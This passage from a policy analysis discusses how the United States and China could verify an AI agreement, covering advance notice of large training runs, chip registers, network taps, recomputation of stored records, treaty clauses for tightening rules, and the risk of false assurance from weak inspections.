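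Daley's example of the fourth step comes from the debate over banning nuclear tests. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a very large cavity, but whether it could do so secretly depended on the geology, the digging and what else might reveal the test. Opponents of a ban made the assumptions most favourable to a cheating state, and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as a reason to reject the ban. Supporters stressed how difficult it would be to muffle a test and what would happen to a state that was caught. Scientific evidence narrowed the range of reasonable answers, but could not settle how much risk governments should accept.

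Daley does not measure how often such loops occur, and negotiators have escaped them. Gate inspections at missile factories reduced what inspectors saw without adding doubt about the banned missile, so the Soviet Union had less reason to restrict the inspections. The closed facility for recomputation is meant to do the same for AI.

Agreeing on the standard in advance would also help. Suppose a treaty specifies a 90% chance of detecting a violation that involves 10,000 of the world's 20.2 million chips. An opponent who later insists on the same chance of detecting a violation that involves 1,000 chips would have to openly defend ten times as many examinations, 46,500 a year instead of 4,650.

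War on the Rocks proposes adding joint tests, in which a panel that both sides trust measures what each method detects and what information it leaks. Any demand for further access would have to be based on the results. Daley expects this to slow the loop but not stop it.

### Advance notice of large training runs

Daley's test case is an agreement that would require much less than a slowdown. A country could carry out any large training run that it declared in advance and let the other side monitor. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a technical secretariat run by both countries would compare these with lists of chips. The secretariat would ask for access only if the evidence suggested a violation.

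A state gains less by breaking this notice rule than by breaking a ban, because it could have trained the same model openly and gains only surprise. Suppose the penalty for being caught is 10, a model the state could not otherwise have is worth 6, and surprise is worth 2. The chance of detection has to exceed 60% to deter a state from breaking the ban, but only 20% to deter it from breaking the notice rule. The penalty would probably be smaller under a notice rule, though, because the other side values the agreement less and will give up less to preserve it. If the penalty fell to 5, the chance of detection would have to exceed 40%.

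A notice rule has weaknesses that inspection can't fix. A country that expects a small lead to become permanent has no reason to warn its rival. A model can also gain new abilities without a new training run, by using more computing to answer questions. And the warning has to come early, because if inspectors discover an undeclared run after the owner has finished and copied the model, the other side has lost the time to respond.

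NIPP, an American national security think tank, objects to the whole approach, arguing that arms control exists to count and cap weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose capability for which countries compete by building up chips, factories, talent and energy. This objection is strong against a cap on AI in general but weaker against a notice rule, which caps nothing and only requires counting chips.

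### Who inspects, and who can change the rules

Three other proposals concentrate on institutions and methods. One is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), written by Chinese and Western researchers for the Safe AI Forum. It begins by turning shared safety goals into concrete claims that someone could check, then describes three complementary ways to check them: human oversight, technical proof and monitoring of the infrastructure. It also considers how the two countries could do research on verification that both would trust.

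*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari and published by Uppsala University, proposes a new international inspectorate. It would continuously monitor data on power grids, chip exports and cloud services, along with data that companies volunteer. An unusual pattern in computing use would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to accuse another. The need for such an accusation has left challenge inspections of chemical weapons unused.

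An automatic trigger needs a threshold, and false alarms would cause unnecessary inspections. At the false-alarm rate of the simulated power meter described earlier, 86 large sites would cause about 31 of these a year, which an inspectorate could manage. Data from power grids and cloud services would probably be noisier. A state could still refuse to admit inspectors, but it would then be breaking a rule rather than responding to an accusation.

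The Uppsala researchers base their case for a new organisation on 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. In treaties with more members, an institution supplied the inspectors 47% of the time. This supports an international inspectorate for a worldwide treaty, but a first agreement may well have only two parties, in which case the same data favour mutual inspection. Pay is another difficulty, because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior AI engineers may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

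MIRI's draft agreement is much stricter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². One H100 running at full theoretical speed performs 10²² operations in about 116 days, so the draft depends on finding nearly all AI chips and watching how their owners use them. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and they describe stages that would lead up to it.

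| Proposal | What inspectors check first | Who checks | How the rules change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Frontiers | The work of leading laboratories, starting with the largest jobs | American and Chinese inspectors inside each other's companies | Governments develop better methods during the slowdown |
| War on the Rocks | Declared training runs above a threshold | A secretariat that both countries run | The object of monitoring changes with the technology; new demands need tested evidence |
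| Shih and colleagues | Concrete claims drawn from shared goals | People, proofs and infrastructure, using methods both sides trust | Methods become more ambitious as AI becomes more capable |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Continuous data on power, chip exports and cloud use | A new international inspectorate | Inspectors keep revising their procedures |
| Scher and colleagues | Where AI chips are, then how owners use them | National agencies and a technical body, under a US-China council | Computing thresholds can change after the agreement takes effect |

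The proposals make different trade-offs over how quickly the rules can change. MIRI's council would start with two members, on the reasoning that fewer parties can change the rules faster, though either member could presumably block a change. A large organisation depends less on any one government, but it has to satisfy many more of them.

### An illustration in three stages

This example shows how an agreement could start with known gaps and close some of them. No government has proposed it, and the dates and quotas are invented. The United States and China agree in 2027 to give notice of every training run above 10²⁷ operations, the highest of the treaty limits discussed earlier. They also agree on three stages of checking.

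| Stage | Checks | Violation still missed | Power granted at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. From 2027 | A chip register and short-notice visits | An undeclared training run on declared chips | The right to attach agreed instruments later |
| 2. From 2028 | Network taps; inspectors challenge one stored record a month | A run hidden behind a few false records | The duty to keep records, and the right to test old ones with new methods |
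| 3. From 2031 | Regular recomputation of thousands of records | Work on hidden chips, and small experiments with tiny results | The right to raise the number of challenges up to a fixed ceiling |

In the first stage, the about 1,450 random examinations a year calculated earlier would give a 90% chance of exposing a run of this size if its chips were in the wrong place or had been tampered with. But the owner could pass every visit and start an undeclared run on the same chips the next day. If the treaty does not already allow instruments, closing this gap will require a new treaty, and perhaps new votes in both legislatures.

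In the second stage, inspectors challenge only 12 of the records behind the taps' commitments each year. This exposes very little confidential information and gives engineers time to learn which faults are normal, but it also means a careful cheat will almost certainly escape detection at first.

The third stage adds a closed facility that recomputes samples every day. This would make it hard to hide a large run behind false records, provided engineers have learned to reproduce training as well as inference. Hidden chips remain a gap in all three stages. Each side could therefore have a small annual quota of visits to undeclared sites, starting in the first year, and use every visit so that no single request implies suspicion.

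### Testing old records with new tools

The second stage is worth more than its 12 challenges suggest, because the commitments do not expire. Suppose a prover hides an undeclared run in 2028 by falsifying one record in every 1,000. The chance that 12 random challenges include a false record is

1 − 0.999¹² ≈ 1.2%.

In 2031 better tools become available, and inspectors use them on 3,000 randomly chosen records from 2028. If the tools always recognise a false record, the chance of detection is now

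1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The commitments stop the prover from altering the records before the verifier tests them, and the verifier does not need to know in 2028 how it will do so.

This can deter cheating in 2028 only if the prover believes that the third stage will happen. If it thinks the odds are even, it faces about a 48% chance of detection, so the penalty has to be a little more than twice the gain. The penalty also has to apply to a three-year-old violation from which the prover has already benefited.

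There are practical limits to using old records. The taps must have been intact when they computed the hashes, so guards and seals have to be in place from the first day of the second stage. Somebody has to keep the old software and model weights working. Based on Cankaya and colleagues' estimate of storage costs, drives for five years of traffic at a site with 100,000 chips could cost up to about €110 million, or roughly 4% of the price of the chips. A prover that fears a new test may also lose the records deliberately. The treaty should therefore treat a missing record as a failed check, and require a second copy so that a prover can't blame the loss on a broken drive.

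The arrangement partly addresses the concern, raised in War on the Rocks, that a rival will mine stored data with better tools, because the verifier holds only hashes and their arrival times. Those times could still reveal how busy a site was, unless the equipment releases traffic on a fixed schedule.

### Clauses that let the parties tighten the rules

How easily one side can stop the second stage depends on what happens if the parties do nothing. Either side can quietly block a stage that needs fresh consent from both by not signing. But if the stage begins on a fixed date unless both agree to postpone it, a side that wants to stop it has to publicly break the agreement or leave.

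The treaty can also set different approval rules for changes in method and changes in scope. A joint commission could approve a new test or raise the number of challenges, while legislatures would have to approve new kinds of site. If the treaty sets a written ceiling on the commission's changes, each legislature will know the most it is accepting. Loosening a check could require ratification even where tightening does not, so that a later majority cannot weaken inspections without it.

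The next stage could start early if inspectors made certain discoveries. For instance, if they found 1,000 unregistered chips at a declared site, regular recomputation could begin as soon as the equipment was ready. Negotiators would agree on these triggers before they knew which side would be affected.

A treaty has to change over time just to stay as strict as it was at the start because, as Scher and colleagues point out, models trained with a given amount of computation keep getting more capable. Suppose the computation needed for a given ability halves every year. After three years, the threshold would have to fall from 10²⁷ to 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations to cover models of the same ability. A run of that size needs about 4,000 H100s for a year instead of 32,000. Inspectors would then have to make about 11,600 examinations a year instead of 1,450, even if the number of chips in the world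 had not grown.

### The danger of false assurance

A weak verification system may give false assurance. Iraq pursued a nuclear bomb while the IAEA was inspecting its declared sites and finding nothing wrong. The danger is greatest if a government acts on that assurance, for example by slowing its own AI labs while a rival secretly continues.

A clean report from a weak inspection system should only slightly lower a government's estimate that the other side is cheating. Suppose the government starts with an estimate of 20%. If inspections would catch a cheat half the time, a clean year lowers the estimate to 11%. If they would catch a cheat only one time in ten, it falls only to 18%. Inspectors can encourage this caution by reporting exactly what they checked, such as "all sampled chips were present" rather than "the state is in compliance".

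The parties can also avoid promising more restraint than they can verify. In the illustration, the countries begin by giving notice of training runs, and they could postpone limits on training until regular recomputation works. If a violation went undetected in the early years, the other country would then lose some warning time, but it would not have fallen behind by limiting its own training. Governments would keep using satellites and intelligence services throughout, and each could still trust its own sources over the inspectors' reports.

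None of this controls how politicians or companies use a clean report. A leader who has staked their reputation on the agreement may overstate its strength, and so may a company that wants fewer export controls.

### Whether the gaps would close

The other objection is that a temporary gap may become permanent, and past agreements give more reason to worry about this. About a quarter of the states without nuclear weapons still have not accepted the IAEA's stronger powers, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors. Companies that have adapted to chip visits may lobby against taps, and governments may get most of the political credit from a weak agreement while giving up little.

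Automatic dates make this less likely, but a government could still refuse to admit engineers with network taps. A stricter clause would end the whole agreement if the second stage did not start on time. That would put pressure on both sides, but it might also end a working register of chips, and New START shows that a treaty can expire without a replacement. A safer clause would let only the restraints lapse and keep the register, visits and stored records in place.

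The gaps are also more likely to close if the tools for the next stage already exist. Scientists spent two decades testing ideas that negotiators later built into the monitoring system of the 1996 nuclear test ban. An article in War on the Rocks recommends much shorter cycles for AI, perhaps starting with separate national exercises or unofficial ones. The Institute for Progress, where Fist and Khan work, recommends that the United States use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The two governments could begin by testing a network tap together on a rack of ordinary servers that hold no secrets. Neither would have to accept a limit on AI to do this.
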